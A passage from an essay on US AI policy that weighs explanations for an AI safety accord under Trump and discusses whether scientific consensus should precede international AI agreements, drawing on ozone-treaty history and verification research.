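Suppose he had let foreign inspectors into American AI laboratories. The probability of his doing so would be 30 per cent if he had been persuaded and 2 per cent if he had not. The same observer's belief that he had been persuaded would then rise from 20 to 79 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible ones, a difficult step would be much better evidence of persuasion than several easy ones.

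Private records could separate the explanations more directly, and so could the administration's behaviour over the next year.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Briefings after which Trump or his advisers gave new reasons in private; limits that remain when they become costly |
| Cost of incidents | Decisions that closely follow outages and bad news; less effort once coverage fades |
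| Industry requests | Company drafts that match the accord; no reaction from the White House when a company misses a date |
| Public pressure | Polling memos in the files; stricter language before elections and in affected states |

From what is public, I think the incidents changed what Trump's officials believed about how AI agents behave, and that the companies shaped the accord. I see no good evidence that anyone changed what Trump wants. The first real test is the 31 December deadline for the companies to hire their auditors.

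### Should scientists agree first?

Many people who want an international agreement on AI think scientists should establish the facts before diplomats negotiate. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who ran an AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an expert body modelled on the UN's climate panel. They argued that politicians needed an impartial account of what AI could do before they could regulate it sensibly. The UN's AI panel and the international review now do much of this work.

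A similar argument applies to military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He wants governments to do this "homework" before a disaster happens. Experts from rival countries could work on it together without revealing much about their weapons, and generals may learn more from such scenarios than from a declaration about human control.

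The opposite case draws on environmental treaties. In *Ozone and Climate* (2006), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann pointed out that governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists were still uncertain about important parts of the problem. On climate change, scientists broadly agreed and governments did much less. If he is right, scientific agreement is neither necessary for a treaty nor enough to produce one. AI could also develop too quickly for governments to wait for scientists to agree.

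His comparison suggests that knowledge of a danger has less influence when acting on it is expensive, as it is for the two leading AI powers. Replacing a few chemicals was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, so governments needed less convincing. The comparison doesn't show that consensus is useless.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that he still sees some value in dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks. But even if they assessed the risks better together, each would still fear that the other would cheat.

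Scientists could do more about that fear than about the assessment. In 2025, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues asked which areas of technical AI safety geopolitical rivals could work on together without giving away too much. They considered methods for verifying what others are doing with AI one of the more suitable areas. If Chinese and American researchers agreed on a way to check how a large data centre was being used, each government could rely less on the other's word.
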